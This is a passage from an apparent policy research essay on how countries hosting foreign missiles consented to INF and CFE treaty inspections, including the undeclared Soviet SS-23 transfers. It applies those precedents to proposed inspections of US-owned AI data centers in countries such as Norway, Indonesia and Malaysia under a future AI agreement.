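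The eastern hosts also consented a second time, by exchanging notes with the United States. East Germany had done so by 24 December 1987, more than four months before West Germany exchanged notes with Moscow. East Germany did not have to wait for a contested vote in parliament, though the three governments had to confirm the eastern agreement under their own constitutional procedures.

The ruling party's newspaper published the agreement the weekend after the signing, but the official gazette did not print it until February 1989, nearly nine months after it took effect. Belgium's Council of State had worried about binding citizens to rules that the country had not officially published.

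### Sovereignty and dependence in East Germany

East German lawyers defended the agreement much as British ministers defended theirs. They argued that a state that freely agrees to inspections is exercising its sovereignty, and that the INF Treaty's provision for inspections in basing countries could not have been carried out without those countries' agreement. They pointed out that East Germany could vet the lists of inspectors and have an offending inspector removed, that its laws stayed in force, and that any new duty would require new consent.

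This reading of the text is fair, but it does not show that East Germany could have refused. In February 1988 Erich Honecker, the country's leader, told party officials that American inspection rights would bring new and complicated tasks for the next 13 years. He promised to carry out the obligations correctly while protecting East Germany's sovereign rights.

Honecker had little say in the missile deployment. Wentker, in *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty*, writes that the Soviet leadership decided in May 1983 to deploy missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia if the West German parliament accepted the American ones. Honecker disliked the plan because he dreaded the cost of preparing the sites and did not want to endanger the trade and loans his government received from West Germany. When he announced the deployment that November, he admitted that it had not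 caused "cheering and jubilation".

East Germany relied on the Soviet Union for cheap oil and could not easily defy it on military matters. It had some freedom elsewhere: Honecker kept up good relations with West Germany despite Soviet disapproval, although Moscow's criticism made him give up a planned visit there in 1984. In November 1986 he publicly called the missiles "devil's stuff" and said they could leave East Germany if the superpowers reached an agreement.

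The East German government therefore had little freedom or reason to refuse inspectors. Many East Germans disliked the missiles too. According to Wentker, the secret police counted more than 400 critical petitions in early 1984, including over a hundred collections of signatures. Western governments faced similar public feeling, but they also had to defend their decisions to opposition parties and in open debate.

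### American inspectors in the east

The treaty gave the Soviet Union 90 days to take its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination sites. By the end of August 1988, the six East German bases and the one in Czechoslovakia should therefore have had no treaty missiles left. American teams landed at Leipzig or Prague, the two points of entry.

The best-documented visit was to Hranice, the Soviet base in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union had removed its SS-12 missiles in March 1988, before the treaty took effect. An American team came in July to confirm that the base had closed, so the first visit was also the close-out inspection, as at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands.

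Richter reports that the Soviet escort team at Hranice included representatives of the host country, and traces their presence to bilateral agreements between Moscow and its two allies. The host took part even though the three-way agreement's definition of escorts mentions only people chosen by the Soviet Union. The western definition allowed the host to nominate at least one escort.

American teams could return to the seven eastern bases under their short-notice quota, but they probably had better uses for most of those visits, because an empty base in East Germany offered less to check than an active one. Richter writes that the teams were particularly interested in bases inside the Soviet Union where the permitted SS-25 had replaced the banned SS-20.

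The inspections in the east do not seem to have gone worse than those in the west, although fewer details survive. This suggests that inspections could run smoothly without full parliamentary approval. Such approval might have mattered more if a later government had wanted to withdraw its consent.

### What German unification changed

When East Germany joined the Federal Republic on 3 October 1990, the unified country had six American and six Soviet sites on its territory. It also had two sets of inspection agreements, one for Soviet visits to the American missile bases and one for American visits to the Soviet ones.

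The treaty on unification extended West Germany's international agreements to the former East Germany, except for those listed in an annex. The annex, in Gesetzblatt (1990), included the Basing Country Agreement and the notes West Germany had exchanged with Moscow. Next to them were agreements on NATO's military headquarters. Germany had promised not to station foreign NATO troops in the east, so it made sense to exclude the headquarters agreements as well.

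The western arrangement thus continued in the old West Germany but did not spread to the former East Germany, where it was not needed because all six American sites were in the west.

The fate of the eastern agreement is harder to establish. Article 12 of the unification treaty required Germany to discuss East Germany's agreements with the other parties and settle whether each would continue, change or lapse. Meanwhile, inspections went on. Richter writes that Germany's verification agency had to escort both Soviet and American teams after unification.

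The legal basis for the American visits to eastern Germany is uncertain. Germany may have kept applying the eastern agreement and the notes East Germany had exchanged with Washington, or it may have negotiated replacements. It could also have consented to each team's visit separately, since any state may invite foreign officials onto its territory.

Unification also put the escorts in an odd position. An American team visiting a former Soviet base near Leipzig was now in a NATO country, but the Soviet Union was still the inspected party under the INF Treaty.

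By January 1993 none of the three states that had signed the eastern agreement existed. East Germany had joined West Germany, the Soviet Union had broken up, and Czechoslovakia had divided into the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Even so, Richter writes that European hosts went on escorting inspectors until May 2001. Continued cooperation between governments seems to have mattered more than continuity among the signatories. But the new governments in Central Europe wanted good relations with Washington, so their willingness to receive American teams was not a severe test of the arrangement.

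### The SS-23s that the treaty did not cover

The INF Treaty did not cover missiles that the superpowers' allies owned. West Germany's Pershing 1As were a well-known example, but the United States did not discover that Soviet allies also had such missiles until more than two years after it signed the treaty.

The SS-23 was a solid-fuel missile whose range placed it in the treaty's shorter-range class. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the Soviet Union transferred 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, 24 to each, two years before it signed the treaty. The Soviet declaration listed none of these 72 missiles.

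The Soviet Union at first declared 200 SS-23s, and raised the number to 239 when the treaty took effect. In October 1989 it announced that it had destroyed all of them. It had given away another 72, so there had been at least 311 in total, and nearly a quarter were not destroyed under the treaty.

The missile transfers became public in March 1990, after an East German news report. An Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990) reports that the State Department asked Moscow about it and learned that all three countries had received missiles. By then, new governments had replaced the communist leaders in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and both confirmed the transfers. East Germany said its missiles had arrived in 1985.

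Early on, the State Department's spokeswoman said that Czechoslovakia alone had reported receiving 72 missiles. That was probably a misunderstanding, since the Arms Control Association gives 72 as the total for all three countries. Officials first needed to know when the missiles had been transferred, because a transfer after the treaty was signed in December 1987 would have violated it, while an earlier one would have put the missiles outside the treaty.

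Moscow relied on this distinction, replying that it had transferred the missiles before signature and that the three recipients were not parties to the INF Treaty. The United States maintained that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because it should have declared and destroyed every SS-23.

Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, made the American complaint at length in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990). He accepted that transfers before signature would not technically have broken the treaty, but argued that Moscow had withheld facts the United States needed when deciding whether to sign and ratify it. He also accused Moscow of hypocrisy for demanding that the West German Pershings be included while hiding the missiles it had given its own allies.

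On the evidence available in 1990, Moscow had the better legal argument, but Hyde's complaint about its conduct was fair. A state's duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty normally begins when it signs, and the INF Treaty did not yet exist in 1985. But the Soviet negotiators must have known, or could have found out, that American officials believed the treaty would eliminate every SS-23. Hyde thought the Soviet military might not have told Gorbachev and his negotiators, which he considered an even bigger problem.

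Hyde reported that the Soviet Union had said the missiles would carry only conventional warheads, but that later information had cast doubt on this. The missiles came with connecting sections that would have let them carry nuclear warheads. That made them more like the West German Pershings with their American warheads.

In February 1991 President Bush told Congress that the annual report on Soviet compliance now included a special report on the SS-23s (Bush, 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*). The United States then dealt directly with the missiles' new owners. It first got the connecting sections destroyed, and by 1997 Germany and the Czech Republic had scrapped their missiles.

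Bulgaria and Slovakia were less willing to destroy their missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, they cited cost, environmental problems and their own security, and apparently turned down another American request in July 1997. The United States had offered to help with the destruction. It could appeal to the aims of the INF Treaty and to an international policy on missile exports that the two countries had agreed to follow, but neither of them had promised under the treaty to destroy anything.

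Richter gives the dates on which each country finished:

| Country | Last SS-23s destroyed |
|---|---|
| Germany (formerly East German missiles) | November 1991 |
| Czech Republic | 1996 |
| Slovakia | October 2000 |
| Bulgaria | October 2002 |

Bulgaria still had missiles more than a year after the INF inspection program ended. No INF inspectors verified the destruction of the missiles in any of these countries.

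The inspection agreements could not have revealed the SS-23s. In the summer of 1988, American teams could enter Soviet bases in East Germany, but the East German army's bases were not on the treaty's list of sites. East Germany had agreed to admit the teams only to sites the treaty covered, and had expressly accepted no further duties. Bulgaria had no listed Soviet bases, so it had no inspection agreement.

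Every inspection could therefore have gone without a problem while the same type of missile stood on another base in the same country. Inspectors could count the missiles a foreign power still owned at its declared sites, but they could not find out whether it had already given some to its hosts. In this case, the transfers were revealed through political change in Eastern Europe.

### Host countries as parties in the CFE Treaty

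The CFE Treaty closed much of this gap by limiting the hosts' own forces as well as foreign forces on their territory. Its *Protocol on Inspection* calls the country that sends forces abroad the "stationing" state and the country that receives them the "host" state. Both were parties to the treaty and had duties to the inspectors.

In principle, the inspected party was the country where the inspection took place. But if a site held only foreign forces' equipment, the country that owned it took over the inspected party's rights and duties inside the site. If a site held equipment from both countries, each was responsible for its own.

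If Russia wanted to inspect an American tank unit in Germany in the early 1990s, it had to notify both Germany and the United States at least 36 hours before its team arrived. Germany issued the visas and approved the flight. The escort team normally included both Germans and Americans, and an American took charge once the inspectors entered the American site. The visit counted against the quota of inspections that the United States had to accept.

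The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the United States could never formally be the inspected party, because none of its territory lay in the area the CFE Treaty covered. It could take on that role only at its own sites in other countries. It could also insist on having a representative present before inspectors entered any building it used under an agreement with the host. The United States kept control of its equipment even though the host was a full party to the treaty.

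The treaty also limited how many of the inspections in a country could fall on foreign forces. For example, suppose a host had 200 units and facilities open to inspection, of which 50 were American. In the first 120 days, inspectors could visit 20% of the total, or 40. Since the Americans had a quarter of the units and facilities, no more than ten of those visits could be to American ones:

200 × 20% = 40; 40 × 50/200 = 10.

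This rule kept American forces from receiving a disproportionate share of the visits. The INF Treaty had limited the visits in each host country but did not need such a rule, because inspectors did not visit the hosts' own forces.

The hosts gained several powers that they had lacked under the INF arrangement:

- **Direct notice:** the inspecting country told the host itself, so London no longer had to wait for Washington to pass on the message.
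- **Choice of inspectors:** any country could strike any name from another's list without giving a reason. INF hosts had needed a crime or an expulsion.
- **Inspections of their own:** hosts could send teams abroad. British inspectors could count Soviet tanks themselves, whereas for Soviet missiles Britain had relied on Washington.

Inspectors could also ask for a challenge inspection outside the declared sites, covering up to 65 square kilometers almost anywhere in the country. These inspections counted against the host's quota. If the INF Treaty had worked this way and covered the allies' missiles, an American team that suspected a hidden SS-23 in East Germany could have asked to search the area.

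The host could still refuse a challenge inspection. Even when it agreed, its escorts could keep inspectors out of buildings or rooms that had only personnel doors up to two meters wide. The rule suited a treaty about large weapons, because a tank would not fit through such a door, but it would have been much less useful for controlling items small enough to fit.

The drawback for the hosts was that the CFE Treaty also opened their own armed forces to inspection. Under the INF Treaty, a Soviet team in Britain could examine the American missile base at Greenham Common but not a British tank regiment. A government that would readily let inspectors see a foreign company's or army's property might hesitate to offer its own.

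Responsibility also became harder to divide. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* takes several paragraphs to explain who was in charge at a site shared by two countries and in the common areas between their units. At an INF missile site, either the United States or the Soviet Union was always in charge.

Having the host countries as parties did not guarantee access either. Russia stopped accepting CFE inspections in December 2007, when it suspended its participation, and left the treaty in 2023. A 1999 revision would have strengthened the host's position. The text published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe normally required foreign forces to have the host's explicit consent in advance, and that consent had to remain in effect. But the revision never came into force, because NATO countries would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova despite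 Russia's earlier promises to withdraw them.

### How far these cases support a general claim

The seven countries that accepted INF inspectors on behalf of a superpower are not seven independent tests, because the two superpowers arranged all the consent in the same few months, using closely matching texts. Every host belonged to one of two military alliances and depended on that alliance's leading member for protection. Most of the CFE parties also belonged to one of these alliances.

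The hosts in both alliances also had reasons to welcome the missiles' removal. A country that profited from a foreign-owned facility, or had no alliance with its owner, might have asked for more in return for its consent or refused it.

The behavior of Bulgaria and Slovakia hints at how such a country might act. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, they no longer had an alliance leader to follow, and they kept their SS-23s for years despite American pressure. The comparison is imperfect because they owned the missiles, while the INF hosts only had to admit visitors to foreign bases. Still, they show that small countries that have made no prior commitment can resist a superpower for a long time.

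The evidence shows that a superpower can quickly arrange inspections on its allies' territory when the hosts also want them, but not how often hosts would agree under other conditions. The SS-23 case supports a firmer conclusion, because one example is enough to prove that a loophole exists. The Soviet Union gave away 72 of these missiles before signing, and neither the treaty nor the hosts' consent to inspections covered them.

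## US-owned AI clusters abroad and the proposals to inspect them

US companies own most of the world's AI computing power and keep some of it in countries such as Norway and Indonesia. Researchers have designed ways to check whether states comply with a future AI agreement, and some of these would require inspectors to enter data centers in those countries.

### How much computing power is abroad

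According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5% (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

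These figures do not show how much US companies own abroad. The best evidence comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of investment was 56%.

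If US companies also ran 56% of the AI computing power outside the United States and China, they would have about a tenth of the world total there:

0.56 × 18% ≈ 10%.

This estimate is very rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and counted operators rather than chip owners. They also could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI investment, so the American share may be higher.

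The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power at six individual sites, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| Site | Chip owner | User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave (US) | Possibly OpenAI | 51,000 |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle (US) | Not listed | 84,000 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale (UK) | Microsoft | 32,000; projected to reach 472,000 in the third quarter of 2027 |
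| Narvik, Norway | Probably Nscale | Probably Microsoft | 265,000 projected for the end of 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | Probably G42 (UAE) | OpenAI | 253,000 projected for December 2026 |
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | Unknown | Not listed | 584,000 |

Only the first two sites are clearly US-owned, and both are small by American standards. The largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is about 29 times as many as Øvrebø and 18 times as many as the site described in Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*.

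Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the Abu Dhabi site will grow to about two million H100-equivalents by early 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. But the latest satellite image behind that projection, from November 2025, showed only two partly finished buildings.

Ownership is sometimes unknown even at very large sites. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the Malaysian data center cost $17.9 billion but lists its chip owner as unknown. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of their missile sites, whereas Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media and other public sources.

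### Landlords, chip owners and customers

Several companies may share control of one cluster. The Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure built the data center at Øvrebø. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, leases space there and owns the chips. The customer may be OpenAI, though Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* marks this as speculative.

Start Campus developed the Sines site, and the British company Nscale owns the chips. Microsoft uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*. If Microsoft sells some of that capacity to its own cloud customers, those customers decide what the chips compute. Microsoft would know who was renting the chips, but it might know little about the programs its customers were running.

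The chip owner often also operates the chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nscale planned to operate 75,000 more chips for Microsoft at two other sites, in Britain and Norway. In such an arrangement the American company is only a customer, though a newspaper might reasonably call the site a Microsoft data center.

This division is normal in the industry. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, get almost all their computing power from cloud providers. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon.

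Customers can also change before a site opens. OpenAI had planned to use the Stargate Norway site, but Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there instead, according to Datacenter Forum's *Stargate Norway* (2026). In *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, Epoch AI did not expect the site's first two buildings to be fully operational until the end of 2026. A treaty annex that named OpenAI as the user would have been out of date before inspections could begin.

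A cluster can also involve three countries without any American chip owner. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI agreed to use two planned data centers in Malaysia that belong to Firmus, an Australian company. An agreement that covered only US-owned clusters would not cover those sites, even if OpenAI trained its most powerful model there.

Some customers of US-owned clusters may even be Chinese. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, as long as they are not on a sanctions list and do not use it for a forbidden purpose. Chinese inspectors at an American cluster in Malaysia could therefore find a Chinese company's work on it.

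### Whose permission an inspector would need

If the United States and China agreed that Chinese inspectors could visit CoreWeave's cluster at Øvrebø, Norway would have to consent before any visit, as the countries that hosted missiles did under the INF Treaty. The inspectors would also need Norwegian visas, and Norwegian officials would probably want a say in what equipment the inspectors brought.

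Besides signing the agreement, the US government might have to license the inspections. Under American export rules, letting a foreign national inspect equipment closely enough to learn controlled technology can count as exporting that technology. CoreWeave might therefore need a Commerce Department license before letting a Chinese engineer examine its servers, even though the servers were already outside the United States.

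CoreWeave controls the servers and has records of how customers use them. Bulk could control the outer gate and hold records of how much electricity the building uses. If OpenAI is the customer, the most sensitive material on the chips is OpenAI's training data, code and model weights. A contract with a customer like that would very likely forbid CoreWeave from showing this material to outsiders.

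The two governments could overcome most of the companies' objections by passing laws. Congress could require CoreWeave and OpenAI to cooperate, and the Norwegian parliament could do the same for Bulk. A landlord or customer would then have no more power to block a treaty inspection than SABCA had at Gosselies. Someone would still have to write those laws and decide who pays if an inspection interrupts a customer's work.

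Sines would be harder for Washington to open to inspectors, because Microsoft, the only American company involved, does not own the chips. Washington would need help from Portugal, where the site is, and from either Nscale or Britain, where Nscale has its headquarters.

A private audit would raise fewer diplomatic problems. CoreWeave could hire an accounting or security firm to count its chips at Øvrebø, and Norway would probably treat this as ordinary business. But China might not trust an auditor that CoreWeave had chosen and paid.

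### What Washington can order a company to do abroad

Under international law, a state can regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. Richardson and colleagues call the second power a "jurisdictional hook". It gives the US government some influence over Oracle's cluster in Batam, even though Indonesia has authority over the site.

The US government's clearest power is over data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American service providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, wherever the data is stored. Congress passed it during a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft had argued that an American warrant did not apply to emails stored there, although its staff could retrieve them from the United States. Richardson and colleagues point out that China also has laws that compel its companies to provide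 data they hold abroad.

An American agency with the right legal authority could likewise order CoreWeave to produce its logs from Øvrebø. Foreign inspectors might then study those logs in Washington, with American permission, without anyone having to enter Norway. CoreWeave could still face conflicting legal duties, since European data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data in response to foreign orders. Inspectors would also have to rely on records the company itself had produced.

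Export licenses give the United States a second power. When the Commerce Department licenses a sale of advanced chips, it can limit who may use them and for what, and require the buyer to report on them. These conditions can also bind foreign buyers. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year in Abu Dhabi. The United States could make later shipments depend on how G42 used the earlier ones.

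The Commerce Department also sends officers abroad to check that buyers are using exported goods as they promised. Even these American officials need the host government's cooperation. In China, for example, they work under a 2004 understanding in which the Chinese commerce ministry arranges the visits and accompanies them.

None of these powers would let the United States send a third country's officials into a data center abroad. It could order CoreWeave to unlock the server room at Øvrebø for a Chinese inspector, and fine the company if it refused. But the order would not bind the Norwegian border police, and CoreWeave could not admit an inspector they had kept out of the country. Richardson and colleagues argue more generally that a legal claim over a data center gives a government real control only if the government can enforce the claim, the company cooperates and international agreements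 allow it.

### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

In 2023, Baker wrote about how lessons from nuclear arms control could apply to AI treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) goes further into what states would have to check. It considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For example, a rule might require a company, before it releases a new model widely, to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

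Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. States would have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips followed the rules, which requires knowing which models, data and code a developer actually used. They would also have to rule out undeclared uses, whether in a known data center or a hidden one.

They propose six layers of verification for both parts. Each would provide largely independent evidence, so if one failed, the others might still reveal a violation. The table summarizes the layers, and its last column follows from how each method works.

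| Layer | What it would check | Would inspectors have to enter the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records that the chips make of their own activity | Perhaps, to confirm that the chips are genuine |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | Yes, to install and examine the taps |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Yes, to install and examine the sensors |
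| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | No |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | No, but they would have to meet the staff |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can discover | No |

The sensor method is a kind of accounting. The chips at Øvrebø can perform about 10²⁰ operations a second at most, according to Epoch AI, and a 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds. Chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum, so suppose that a well-run program achieves 40% of it. Over a month, the cluster should then perform about:

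10²⁰ × 2.6 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose that CoreWeave declares jobs that add up to 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations, while the power meters show that the chips were busy all month. The missing 0.3 × 10²⁶ could be a secret training run, or an honest customer's program could have been inefficient and achieved only 27% of the maximum. Inspectors could not tell these apart without a good estimate of how efficiently each program should run, and Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved research problems.

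Their method would also rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results matched. This would probably require a separate, smaller cluster that both sides trusted, with guards or seals to stop either from tampering with it. The two sides would have to agree on where to put that cluster. If it was in Norway, the Norwegian government would host a permanent part of the verification system as well as occasional visits by inspectors.

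The chip-based and device-based layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but they work only if some of the people who know about a violation are willing to talk or bad at lying.

The host country would still have an interest in verification that didn't require entering the building. A Norwegian engineer who reported CoreWeave to a foreign inspectorate would want to know whether Norwegian law protected her from dismissal or prosecution. Foreign officials would also need Norway's permission to interview her in Kristiansand. Spying would avoid the need for permission, but it would probably break Norwegian law.

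### Visits, cameras and guarded gates

Other designs rely more directly on physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now. Inspectors could visit data centers, chip factories and storage sites, on a schedule or by surprise. However, visits take a lot of labor, and nobody watches the sites between them.

The same work cites a proposal for four levels of assurance in AI audits. The highest level, which its designers did not yet consider feasible, combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips, and continuous monitoring for deception. This is consistent with the more optimistic rating, because counting chips in a data center is much easier than finding out what a customer has computed on them. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering students' questions.

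*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more permanent presence. Everything that went in or out, especially AI chips, would pass through gates that both sides monitored. International inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to make sure nobody removed, added or altered any. The paper estimates that joint monitoring of the gates could be ready in less than two years, because data centers already have fences and cameras.

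It cites START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as the precedent for the gates. The INF Treaty had similar monitoring at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in the United States, the treaty's two parties. Hosting a guarded gate at Øvrebø would be a greater burden on Norway than any INF visit was on Belgium, because foreign officials might have to live nearby for years.

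*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The new agency would start trial inspections of data centers in its fifth phase. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, under rules that protect trade secrets. The paper cites American drug companies, which lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

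A size threshold would also reduce the number of host countries involved. At a threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents, only one of the six foreign sites in the table, Johor Bahru, would be open to inspection now. Abu Dhabi would join it if the site grows as Epoch AI projects. A state could avoid inspection by spreading its chips over several smaller sites, so the threshold would need a rule for clusters that work together over a network.

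### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most far-reaching of these designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement.

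Verification is central to the proposal because the two leading members would not trust each other. To enforce a limit on training, they would have to know where the chips were and roughly what each large cluster was doing. That would require at least some of the monitoring proposed in the other designs, including at American clusters in third countries.

A host country could consent to inspections by joining the coalition. If Norway joined, it could accept inspections at Øvrebø as a member, and the agreement could specify what the inspectors might do there. If Norway stayed out, the United States and China would need its consent separately, as the United States and the Soviet Union needed the consent of the basing countries for inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty.

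MIRI argues that the agreement could still work if some countries stayed outside it, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect violations elsewhere. This may well be true of a country that depends on imported chips, but cutting off supplies does little about the chips a country already has. Even if this pressure worked, inspectors would still need a document permitting them to enter and defining their legal status.

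*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, bases its provisions on historical precedents. The draft states that its writers are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". It is meant to show which provisions might be useful, so it would be unfair to expect finished rules on visas and immunity.

Where these designs discuss inspection, the precedents they cite include the IAEA, START and the Biological Weapons Convention, but not the Basing Country Agreement. Using the IAEA as a model may explain why host consent gets little attention. A country accepts IAEA inspectors through its own agreement with the agency, and that agreement covers nuclear facilities on its territory regardless of who owns them. Host consent is also seldom an issue in two-party treaties such as START if the sites are on the parties' own soil.

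Baker and colleagues' selected list of open problems includes chip design, network taps, funding and pilot programs, but not the consent of third countries. The omission is understandable in a report about technical feasibility, but even a network tap that works perfectly is useless if the host country does not allow it through customs.

### Politics in late 2026

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI clusters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for international oversight of AI, but not for a specific inspection system. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and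 more openness about serious incidents.

Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Verifying a model's risks might require only internet access to it, but verifying that nobody is secretly training a larger one would require much more.

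Possible host countries also have their own aims. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A government asked to admit inspectors to an American cluster might request a share of the cluster's computing time in return.

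President Donald Trump brought together leading technology executives in Washington in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

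On 19 November 2026, two Democrats in Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of binding rules called the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists required safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. The act's name suggests a role for federal evaluators, and Maloy said it would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work.

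An American official carrying out such an evaluation could test a model that OpenAI had trained in Norway without needing anything from the Norwegian government. But she would need Norway's permission to count the chips at Øvrebø in person, and the act could not give a Chinese inspector the right to go with her.

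## How far the missile-base arrangement fits AI clusters

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the inspection system of the INF Treaty and its successors. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, secrecy, cost and missing legal precedent would be no worse problems for AI than those nuclear negotiators had managed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) found "a suggestive precedent" for data centers in the limited, highly structured inspections that count missile hardware.

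Both comparisons are about what one rival may check at the other's facilities. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a real agreement would need help from other states that host chips, but leaves them out of its worked example for simplicity. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does have a rule for one state's facilities on another's territory, in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The table shows how much of the comparison with the 1987 host countries has published support and how much is inference.

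| Feature in 1987 | Version for AI clusters | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty between the main rivals | A US-China agreement on AI | Published: Scher and colleagues propose one, and Daley uses one as a test case |
| A joint agreement between the owner's state and the hosts | The United States with Norway, Indonesia and others | Inference |
| Short notes between each host and the rival | Norway with China, for example | Inference |
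| The owner's state answers for the site | The United States answers to China for CoreWeave's cluster in Norway | The Chemical Weapons Convention has this rule for states' own facilities; applying it to companies is inference |
| Consent for a fixed term | Norway consents once, for several years | Inference |

### Why the arrangement is worth copying

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries also began a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

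In November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers, explores what the two countries could and could not verify. Neither the agreement nor the research gives anyone the right to enter a building.

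If an AI treaty were signed, a joint agreement with the host countries would save time. In 1987, five host countries signed a single agreement three days after the INF Treaty was signed. If Washington had negotiated with each one separately, each would have had a reason to wait and see what the others got.

The notes kept each host country's dealings with Moscow very limited. The British note, printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, has four substantive paragraphs. With a similar note, Norway could admit Chinese inspectors without negotiating an AI treaty with China or judging whether the United States was complying with one.

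The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is open to every country and not just to Cold War allies, divides responsibility the way the 1987 arrangement did, at least on paper. A state whose facility stands on another member's territory has the rights and duties of the inspected party there, and the host must help the inspectors do their work.

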